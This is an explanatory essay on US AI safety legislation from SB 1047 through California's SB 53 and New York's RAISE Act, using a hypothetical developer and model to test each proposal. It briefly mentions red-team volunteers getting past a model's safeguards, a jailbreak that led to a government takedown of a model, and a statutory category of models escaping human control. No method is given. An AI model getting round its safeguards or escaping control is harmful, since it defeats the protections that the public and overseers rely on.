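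With so little left to enforce in advance, Anthropic thought the Frontier Model Division was unnecessary and asked legislators to drop it. It worried that an office with a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models could hurt start-ups as well as large developers. The Government Operations Agency, an existing body, would keep the power to raise the threshold so that the law covered fewer models.

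Anthropic also wanted to remove rules it considered unnecessary or unrelated to catastrophe. One required uniform prices for computing and AI models. Another required cloud providers to check large customers, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that a short deadline could distract the people dealing with the incident. If a court wanted a model out of circulation, Anthropic proposed that the developer lock away a minimal number of copies instead of deleting an asset that had taken enormous resources to create.

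Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is harder to defend. It wanted the bill to protect employees who reported false statements about a protocol or a failure to follow it, and feared that broader wording would encourage leaks of company secrets. Suppose an engineer at Northgate thinks that thirty volunteers are too few to test Heron safely. Northgate has made no false statements and is following its protocol, so under Anthropic's wording the engineer would have had to rely on existing labor law. But if the state lets companies decide what their protocols contain, it badly needs to hear from employees who think a protocol is inadequate.

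### Would liability make companies careful?

Anthropic called its alternative "deterrence." It argued that a developer knows its model better than any state official does, so the law should hold the developer liable for a catastrophe and let it decide how to prevent one. Anthropic thought this might even appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could choose not to prepare for one and would be liable if they were wrong.

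Anthropic also argued that a developer should share the blame when someone else uses its AI system to commit a crime. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

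Suppose Heron's longer training run costs $150 million. In a test, two of thirty volunteers get past the model's safeguards. Northgate's protocol allows release despite this result, and the company releases the model in 2026. The attorney general thinks the test is too small to give reasonable assurance.

Under the July text, the attorney general could sue immediately for a penalty of up to 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million. Under the version the California Legislature passed in August, that penalty would apply only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk. If an attacker later used Heron to cause $800 million in damage to water systems, a court would consider how good Northgate's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols. Northgate's defense would be weak if its rivals had all used 300 volunteers,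 but good if the company had followed the best protocol in the industry.

Now suppose that Northgate could spend another $5 million on testing and safeguards, which would cut the chance of the attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. If it expects to pay for all the damage either way, its average losses are:

without the extra work: 0.01 × $800 million = $8 million

with the extra work: 0.002 × $800 million = $1.6 million

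The work costs $5 million and saves $6.4 million on average, so a company that cares only about money would do it. But if Northgate has only $300 million to lose, the work reduces its average loss from $3 million to $0.6 million. That saves $2.4 million, which is less than the work costs, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to make such a company do it.

Deterrence is therefore weakest when the possible harm far exceeds what the company can pay, the situation the bill was meant for. A $15 million penalty before the attack would avoid this problem because Northgate could pay it, but the state might be penalizing the wrong thing, which is the problem Anthropic described. The state could be fairly confident in requiring a larger test, but in 2024 nobody could be as confident about which safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

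### What Anthropic got

Wiener accepted many of the changes. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first major generative AI developer to signal publicly that it would work with him on the bill. Wiener said he would not agree to amendments that made the bill weak.

| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Mostly granted for penalties, but not for court orders |
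| Let the quality of a protocol affect liability | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but the Government Operations Agency took on some of its work |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices | Granted |
| Remove the threat of perjury | Granted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly granted; the attorney general would also get a copy and could see the full text |
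| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Partly granted, with a $10 million minimum |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused; the deadline stayed at 72 hours |

In one respect, the final bill was weaker than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic was willing to let the state punish a company that had no protocol at all. Under the final bill, the attorney general could seek a court order against such a company, but could collect the penalty based on computing costs only if there was harm or an imminent risk.

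Other changes went against Anthropic. The July text allowed court orders only against a model that had done harm or was an imminent threat, but the final text dropped that condition. Legislators also moved the start of mandatory annual audits from 2028 to 2026. The auditors would have to follow state regulations, but developers would not have to adopt their recommendations.

On 21 August, Amodei sent Governor Gavin Newsom a second letter. Anthropic (2024) considered the bill about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain, and Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it.

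He put honesty about safety frameworks first among the bill's benefits. Some companies still had no framework and others were vague about theirs, and he wrote that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its framework or its test results. He also thought the bill would discourage careless development and give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use the law. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which could let the state indirectly control what protocols contained. The attorney general might also overreach by seeking court orders before any harm occurred. Both worries are reasonable, but without any power to influence protocols or seek early court orders, the state could have done little before a disaster.

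### OpenAI and Google prefer other rules

The same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, who had answered the US senators three weeks earlier, wrote that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to manage. He argued that California and those agencies would both be worse off if they competed for scarce specialists. He also warned that different state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

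Kwon's point about expertise is a good one, but he did not discuss the bill's requirement that developers consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. With that guidance, California would not have had to rely entirely on its own expertise.

Kwon also did not propose a federal rule to replace the bill. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, on the AI Safety Institute, access to research computing and AI education, but none would have required OpenAI to test a model or publish a protocol. He did not mention the federal licensing agency that Altman had asked the Senate for 15 months earlier.

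Kwon never named OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or used it to argue for or against the law. He did cite OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort that he said made a state law unnecessary. In one passage, he wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which he said included those commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and OpenAI had made the commitments three months before Biden issued this one. Kwon gave the correct sequence elsewhere in the letter.

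A coalition of business groups made a similar case in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024). The groups told legislators that no amount of adjustment could fix the bill. They wanted a national approach and pointed out that many of their members had signed the White House commitments.

Google's position is less clear. It expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. It is not established whether Google cited its Frontier Safety Framework, then about three months old, to argue for or against the bill.

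### Wiener and the former employees reply

Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company that offered its services to Californians (Fortune, 2024). A company that moved to Texas would still have to comply or give up the California market. Moving would therefore not let companies escape the law, but OpenAI's worry about a patchwork of state laws remained, since a company selling in every state might have to follow fifty different laws.

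Wiener also argued that the bill would write into law promises the largest AI companies had already made, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

On 22 August, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo told Newsom and legislative leaders that OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to most of what the bill required (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024). They argued that the company's opposition to the bill raised questions about "the strength of those commitments". Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's policy staff. Saunders repeated his broader criticism of the company to the US Senate the following month.

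They wrote that OpenAI's objections were unconstructive and did not seem to be in good faith. They argued that the federal bills OpenAI supported would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, and that members of Congress had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. If Congress changed its mind, they added, it could override California's law.

A company can sincerely keep a promise and still not want a court to enforce it. The bill also added audits, penalties and liability, so OpenAI had more to object to than having its own commitments written into law. But the former employees were right that OpenAI proposed almost no changes to the bill in its letter. Anthropic had told legislators which clauses to change and roughly how.

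### Had Anthropic weakened the rule it once wanted?

Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's, but disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. TechCrunch reported on the amendments under the critical headline *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Wiener told TechCrunch that the amendments were "very reasonable" and that he believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

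The amendments weakened the bill, and Anthropic had changed its position since July 2023, when Amodei asked the Senate for tests that models must pass before release. A year later, Anthropic opposed letting the state penalize a company for inadequate tests unless there was harm or an imminent risk. Northgate would now set its own limit, and a court might review that limit after an attack.

Anthropic's reason was that safety testing was immature, but Amodei had wanted a pass mark in 2023 despite this. Since then, Anthropic had spent a year running its own policy and had found that even a company that wanted the policy to work had trouble interpreting it. That experience is good evidence against writing the details into a statute, but weaker evidence against letting a regulator reject a plainly careless test.

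Anthropic also had a political reason. Amodei wrote in August that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit all regulation of catastrophic risk, and that the bill's supporters had recognized this too late. He also thought disclosure alone was not enough, because a company could publish a very weak protocol and face only public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives, and suggested liability, private regulators or rules on insurance. Insurance could help when a company is too small to pay for damage it causes, because its insurer would have money at stake and could charge more for careless testing.

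The timing is the weakest part of Amodei's argument. He thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. Anthropic's exception for imminent risks would help only if officials recognized such a risk in time, and the company had asked legislators to abolish the office most likely to recognize one.

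Amodei had praised the amended bill for leaving the details of a protocol to the company. When Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, however, it contrasted that law with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 effort.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9 the next day, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

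Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Newsom (2024) did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he disagreed that the state had no role in national security risks from AI. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and called for proactive guardrails with clear and enforceable consequences.

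Governor Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. Google and Anthropic had both warned federal officials about relying on compute alone. But this objection is a reason to extend the bill to dangerous smaller models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

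Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This would be a strong objection to a law about loans or hiring, but like Google's 2023 plan for industry regulators, it does not address the case of someone who uses Heron to attack a water supply.

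Finally, he wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are developing, and to keep pace with the technology. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, but he promised to keep working with the legislature on a law.

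## October 2024: Anthropic's case for narrowly targeted regulation

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on its website. In it, the company described in general terms the kind of law it would support and asked governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months. It offered its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then a year old and newly revised, as a prototype for that law, much as Amodei had at Bletchley Park.

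Anthropic argued that AI systems were quickly becoming able to help people cause catastrophes. It said that a company could follow an RSP and still compete, but that outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping to its policy. It therefore wanted the law to require companies to have policies like the RSP, publish them and be honest about them. Its case for having a law was stronger than its description of what the law would contain.

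### Were the risks rising fast?

Anthropic relied heavily on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can solve real-world software problems, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The last row of the table updates Anthropic's figures to the end of 2025.

| | SWE-bench | GPQA, hardest section |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2) | 38.8% (when the test came out) |
| First half of 2024 | 13.5% (Devin) | 59.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
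| Autumn 2024 | 49% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 77.3% (OpenAI's o1) |
| Best models, end of 2025 | About 80% | More than 90% |

Anthropic put the human expert score on GPQA at 81.2 percent. OpenAI's o3 model passed that in December 2024, less than two months after the essay. AI models have now largely solved both tests, so the tests are of little use for comparing the leading models.

Progress on SWE-bench was very fast, though a bit slower than it looks. Claude 2 attempted the full set of problems, while the 49 percent comes from a subset that people had checked to remove unclear or faulty ones.

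A bigger problem is that neither test measures danger. Northgate could not learn from a coding score whether Heron would help an amateur seize a water utility's controls. Anthropic therefore added some evidence more directly related to the harm. Its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, had found that current models could already assist with a broad range of hacking tasks. The UK AI Safety Institute had found that several models answered science questions about as well as experts with doctorates.

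Anthropic admitted that frontier models were still only slightly more useful to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than existing software and the internet, but it expected the gap to grow rapidly. Three weeks later, Amodei told a conference in San Francisco that current models were "not smart enough" or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*).

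The case for urgency therefore depended on a forecast, which turned out to be a good one for hacking. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The later evidence on biology, including Anthropic's 2025 trials, is more limited.

### Could a competitive company live with an RSP?

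By October 2024, Anthropic had released several models under its RSP, and it thought the policy had changed how the company worked. Developers usually build up security and safety testing after something goes wrong, but the RSP had committed Anthropic to pay for both in advance, and several teams had to hire faster to be ready. The policy had also forced staff to spell out how a disaster might happen, which is easy to leave vague. Much of this work then helped Anthropic meet its voluntary commitments to the White House and at Bletchley Park. The company concluded that AI developers could comply with such policies "while remaining competitive in the marketplace".

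But the first year was an easy test because all of Anthropic's models were still at safety level 2. The company had prepared for the costly level 3 safeguards but had not yet had to release a model under them.

Anthropic was less confident by February 2026, when it substantially rewrote the RSP. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while other developers did not. That is hard to square with the claim that a company can follow a strict policy and stay competitive, but it strengthens the case for a law, which could make rivals slow down too. In its October 2024 essay, Anthropic gave a milder reason for making the policies enforceable, that society would want reassurance that companies were keeping their promises.

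### Transparency

Anthropic thought an effective law needed transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and simplicity.

To meet the transparency requirement, Northgate would have to publish risk evaluations of every new generation of models and a safety framework setting out its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Someone would then check that both were accurate.

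This would still leave Northgate a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Anthropic asked only for a "high level" description of the thresholds, so Northgate could write that it adds safeguards when a model substantially helps amateurs attack infrastructure, without mentioning its alarm level of five volunteers. Anthropic also did not say whether the evaluations must include failed attempts. Northgate might report the two volunteers who got past Heron's final filter and leave out the six who got past the first one. It would have a good reason to withhold a full account of how those six did it, since that would be useful to attackers, but that reason would not apply to the number.

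The accuracy check matters most, and Anthropic described it only as "some mechanism". How often anyone checks determines how large the penalty for lying has to be. Suppose that Northgate can save $20 million by reporting two successes when it really counted six, and that an inspector examines one report in ten closely enough to find out. If the company cares only about money, lying stops paying when:

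0.1 × fine > $20 million, so the fine must exceed $200 million

If the inspector examined half the reports, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough. The July text of SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for Northgate's first violation at $15 million. Anthropic did not suggest an inspection rate or a penalty.

### Incentives against weak policies

Anthropic recognized that honesty is not enough, because "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". If Northgate openly raised its alarm level from five volunteers to fifteen, Heron's seven successes would not trigger it. Anthropic listed several ways to discourage weak practices.

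| What the government could do | What would happen to Northgate's alarm level of fifteen |
|---|---|
| Name the threats that frameworks must address, under a standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies | Northgate would have to plan for attacks on infrastructure, and a regulator could object if fifteen was unreasonable |
| Set standards that frameworks must meet | Northgate would have to lower the number if it fell short of the standard |
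| Compare frameworks and hold companies to account if theirs are obviously worse than the best | Officials would see that rivals used five and demand an explanation |
| Encourage safe practices indirectly | Probably nothing at first, though an insurer might charge more |

Anthropic did not explain what it meant by indirect encouragement, but in his August letter to Newsom, Amodei had suggested liability, private regulators and rules on insurance.

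These options differ greatly. Officials who set detailed standards could end up with the kind of state control over protocols that Anthropic had fought in SB 1047, while if they only compared frameworks, Northgate might face no more than a written warning. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure which mechanism was best and felt strongly only that it should be flexible, so a legislator following its advice would still have had to make the hardest choice in the bill.

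Of the four options, naming the threats and requiring a reasonable response looks best while the science is immature. A regulator can tell that an alarm level of fifteen is too high without knowing whether the right level is four or six. At fifteen, Northgate would not act until half of a group of amateurs could seize a city's water supply.

### Simplicity

Anthropic wanted any rules to be "as surgical as possible" and easy to understand and carry out. It feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes. Rules like those it wanted would require Northgate to publish its hacking tests, but would not also regulate how it priced access to Heron, as an early version of SB 1047 would have done.

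Nearly everyone opposes unnecessary burdens, but people disagree about which burdens are unnecessary. Anthropic and California's legislators, for example, had already disagreed that summer over customer checks by cloud providers and protection for whistleblowers.

### What Anthropic wanted the law to leave alone

Anthropic ended the essay by answering people who doubted that AI needed regulation or who wanted a different kind. One question was why governments should regulate general models rather than particular uses.

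Anthropic argued that regulating AI by use does not suit products such as Claude and ChatGPT, which have no single use. The same chatbot can summarize a document, write code or, in principle, help with an attack. Anthropic accepted that distinctions by use may make more sense for businesses that build a model into their own products, but noted that most of those products still let customers interact with the model. It added that a frontier model requires hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and is therefore easier for officials to track than its countless uses.

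Matt Perault (2025) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite case three months later in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He wrote that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how they build it. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, he argued, but doesn't tell anyone how to make hammers. He thought existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already covered most harmful uses of AI, and that prosecutors needed training more than they needed new rules for models.

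His argument works well for fraud, where a court can punish the culprit and perhaps return the money, but badly for an attack that kills thousands of people, especially if the attackers are abroad or expect to die. Governments also regulate how companies make aircraft and medicines, and Heron is more like these than a hammer, because its customers cannot inspect it and its maker can do a lot to make it safer.

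The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explored another option, regulating the company itself. Oversight could then cover dangers that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems. Anthropic's plan was already implicitly close to this approach, since a safety framework applies to a whole company.

Anthropic also did not want the law to set rigid tests, because the science of measuring AI's risks was so young. Amodei later gave a better reason, based on the company's own experience, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (not the company policy page of the same title). He wrote that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that mattered very little were likely to end up taking 95 percent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. The 95 percent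 sounds like a figure of speech, but the problem is plausible. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a legislature may take years to change a law.

Anthropic wanted the law to be neutral toward open-weight models. If uniform tests showed that open models were more dangerous, or less dangerous, the rules could reflect that. If open models carried a special risk, for example because anyone can fine-tune them on new data, Anthropic wanted the rules to push their developers to deal with it.

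A neutral rule can still affect developers very unevenly. If Northgate published Heron's weights, a fair test would have to remove the safeguards first, as an attacker could, and Heron would fail. The failure would reflect a real difference in risk rather than bias in the test, but developers of open models would reasonably expect to fail more often.

Anthropic left deepfakes and child safety out of its proposal. It said it was working on these problems in other ways, and that the essay was about risks that existing rules did not address well and that came from models trained with a great deal of computing power. This fit its wish for a focused law, but it would not have satisfied the House of Lords committee, which had complained in February about too much attention to high-stakes risks.

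### Federal law first, with states as a fallback

Anthropic preferred a federal law because it would apply one set of rules across the country, draw on federal agencies' greater knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and strengthen the United States' position in talks with other governments. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, so it wanted to pursue federal and state laws at once, with state law as a backstop. It gave the same reason when it endorsed California's next AI bill in September 2025, writing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

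Anthropic hoped that other countries would use the same principles and recognize one another's standards. Northgate could then satisfy several governments with one set of tests, which would cost less than running a different set for each.

Anthropic added, in a single sentence, that federal regulation could pre-empt (override) state regulation. It attached no conditions, which was a mistake. Suppose California made Northgate publish its failed tests, and Congress then passed a weaker law that required only a framework and pre-empted California's. The public would learn less about Heron than before Congress acted.

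In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would be better than no rules, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. The Senate removed the moratorium that July. Anthropic attached a condition to pre-emption in its 2026 proposals.

### No enforcer and no pass mark

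Anthropic wrote that many approaches could meet its criteria and that it was "not wedded to any one in particular". It wanted a proposal that enough people could support, which was understandable a month after the veto. But it could be precise, as it had been in its July letter on SB 1047, and in October it did not even say which kind of body should enforce the law.

Anthropic also did not ask for a law requiring models to pass a test. The law could still have some force before a release. If Northgate's published framework promised to hold back any model that helped more than two volunteers, and the company released Heron after it had helped six, its statement would be false and the state could presumably punish it. But Northgate could avoid this by raising the limit to six the week before the launch.

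In the summer of 2023, Anthropic had asked for mandatory outside red teaming, and Amodei had asked for tests that models must pass. The October essay does not call for mandatory outside tests, unless they were meant to be part of the mechanism for checking companies' statements, which it leaves unspecified.

In June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little in those years. The company saw that AI might become very dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so an early law could easily have missed the worst risks. He also wrote that most policymakers and companies had been hard to persuade, and that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

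That frank admission would have helped readers in 2024. Anthropic told them that the framework would be imperfect, but not that it had tailored its request to what seemed politically possible. A reader who took the essay at face value could have thought Anthropic believed these three elements were all that the danger required.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had settled on transparency as the right approach for that period. His account also omits that in October 2024 the company had said transparency alone would not produce strong policies and had asked for incentives as well.

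### Too weak or too strict?

Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped the RSP, had already criticized reliance on voluntary policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post from October 2023. He argued that some developers would probably never adopt such policies, that nobody would oversee them adequately, and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to choose for themselves. Anthropic's plan would require the holdouts to write a framework, and it would provide oversight if the accuracy check was serious. But companies would still choose how much safety to provide unless a government picked one of the stronger incentives.

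In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), law professor Peter Salib found it puzzling that writers who wanted targeted rules against AI disasters kept opposing the targeted bills that legislators proposed. He was not writing about Anthropic, which fits the pattern only in part, since it had helped rewrite SB 1047 and then cautiously favored it. Still, Anthropic wrote in October that the bill had failed to win over enough stakeholders, without mentioning that the company itself had stopped short of asking Newsom to sign it.

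Other safety advocates asked when detailed rules would ever be timely if Anthropic expected far more dangerous systems within a few years. Anthropic's defenders replied that the content of a rule mattered more than its date. They were willing to make developers adopt frameworks or face liability right away, but thought that writing the tests of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open what evidence would justify a pass mark.

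Opponents of regulation thought Anthropic wanted too much. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Perault's firm, had argued that restricting AI means restricting math. At the San Francisco conference, Amodei answered that the brain and the whole universe are just math too. He was right that being math doesn't show whether something is dangerous.

Anthropic gave a more substantial answer in writing to the charge that rules slow innovation. It wanted tests that would quickly identify models with no catastrophic abilities, so that their developers faced no further delay. It conceded that some burden was unavoidable, but argued that safety research had often produced unexpected benefits for AI in general and that better security would protect companies from theft.

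Anthropic's case included no answer to the charge of regulatory capture. J. D. Vance, then a senator, had told a hearing that rules written under pressure from incumbents would help those incumbents, as quoted in a reader's comment on *AI #89*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. In 2025, Reason accused Amodei of asking the government to obstruct his rivals. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused people who warned about AI of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He was still making the charge against Amodei in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

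Anthropic had an interest in a rule it already followed, since it had a year's head start on any rival that would have to write a framework from nothing. But the lack of a required test for models, which bothered safety advocates, also weakens the accusation of regulatory capture, because a law without one would do little to keep competitors off the market. The accusation would be stronger if a regulator set detailed standards based on the RSP, an option Anthropic left open. Anthropic could have answered much of the accusation in 2024 by proposing to exempt small developers, but it didn't say which companies the law should cover.

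### The eighteen months

Anthropic's deadline for passing a law expired at the end of April 2026. The company had hoped that everyone involved would agree on a framework within a year, leaving about six months to pass it. This schedule was not especially cautious. Anthropic reminded readers that about a year earlier it had warned of real risks within two to three years, so a law passed on the last day might already have been late.

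Five days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump won the presidential election. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, as he had promised. In February 2025, Vance, by then vice president, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. By the end of April 2026, Congress had not passed a law like the one Anthropic wanted.

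Anthropic's fallback, state legislation, had more success. California's law requiring developers to publish their frameworks took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York had also passed one. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Anthropic published a framework to comply with California's law and noted that much of it had evolved from practices the company had followed for years.

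Anthropic also warned that if governments waited, they might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress and still failed to prevent the risks. Two episodes in 2026 looked much like this, although neither involved a new law.

The White House intervened in the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found many vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepted that private companies should not decide alone how to release such abilities, but objected that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. In theory, Anthropic could have ignored the request, but that risked worsening its already bad relationship with the administration.

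Then, in June, the administration acted against Claude Fable, a model for general use, and Anthropic had to take it down temporarily. Officials blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *AI #173*, another issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and other companies' models and an older Claude model could easily identify the weaknesses it found. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who often oppose AI regulation, called the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem," as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They expected companies to hold back useful models if the government kept using its export control powers without explanation.

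Anthropic's warning therefore holds up well, but it is less clear that its plan would have prevented what happened. Published frameworks and test results might have helped officials judge Mythos Preview and Fable more calmly, and California's law had already made some of that information public. But the White House had no legal power to stop a release and no threshold for using one. Anthropic had not asked for either in October 2024, though it was asking for both by June 2026.

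## The duty to publish a framework becomes law, and what the companies asked for next

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not require a model to pass any test before release. Newsom had convened a group of experts after the veto to draft a policy on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 adopted key parts of the group's report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted.

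In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but wrote that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public.

### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure Anthropic had suggested for audits in June 2023. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Fine-tuning counts toward the total. If Northgate chose Heron's shorter training run and then spent another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning, it would still cross the line:

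(9 × 10^25) + (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the one in the companies' 2023 frameworks. But the incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Heron coaches amateurs who carry out the attack themselves, so SB 53 probably would not require Northgate to plan for such an attack, which is a surprising gap in a law about catastrophic risk. The law would apply if the amateurs only had to name a water utility and Heron did the rest. The examples below assume that Heron has become this capable.

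Northgate's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the corresponding safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no thresholds, so Northgate can keep its existing thresholds. Northgate rarely uses outside assessors, and it could comply by saying so, because the law does not require an outside assessment.

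When Northgate releases Heron, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved. It could leave out the six volunteers who got past the first filter, unless omitting them made the summary materially misleading. It could also raise its limit from two to six just before the launch. SB 53 would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but by then Heron could have been on sale for weeks.

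Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, when legislators insisted on 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. If a thief copied Heron's weights, the theft itself would count only if it led to death or bodily injury, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

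SB 53 protects the engineer who thinks thirty volunteers are too few better than Anthropic's 2024 wording would have. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that Northgate's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and does not have to show that the company lied or broke its own rules. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it does not mention contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

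The penalties are the weakest part. A large developer that breaks its own framework, lies about it or fails to report an incident faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Suppose again that Northgate can save $20 million by reporting two successes when it counted six. Even if the state were certain to find out, and charged three separate violations, lying would pay:

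$20 million − (3 × $1 million) = $17 million

Northgate might still be honest to protect its reputation, but it would have that incentive even without a law. SB 53 also left out SB 1047's annual audits and court orders against developers.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the summer of 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, which was close to a pre-release safety standard, is not in the final law.

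Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry. The changes cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

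The New York State Senate's text of the amendments copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap for attacks like Heron's. It differs mostly in how the state would supervise developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What a framework must describe | How the developer approaches the listed matters | How it handles them, "in detail" |
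| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
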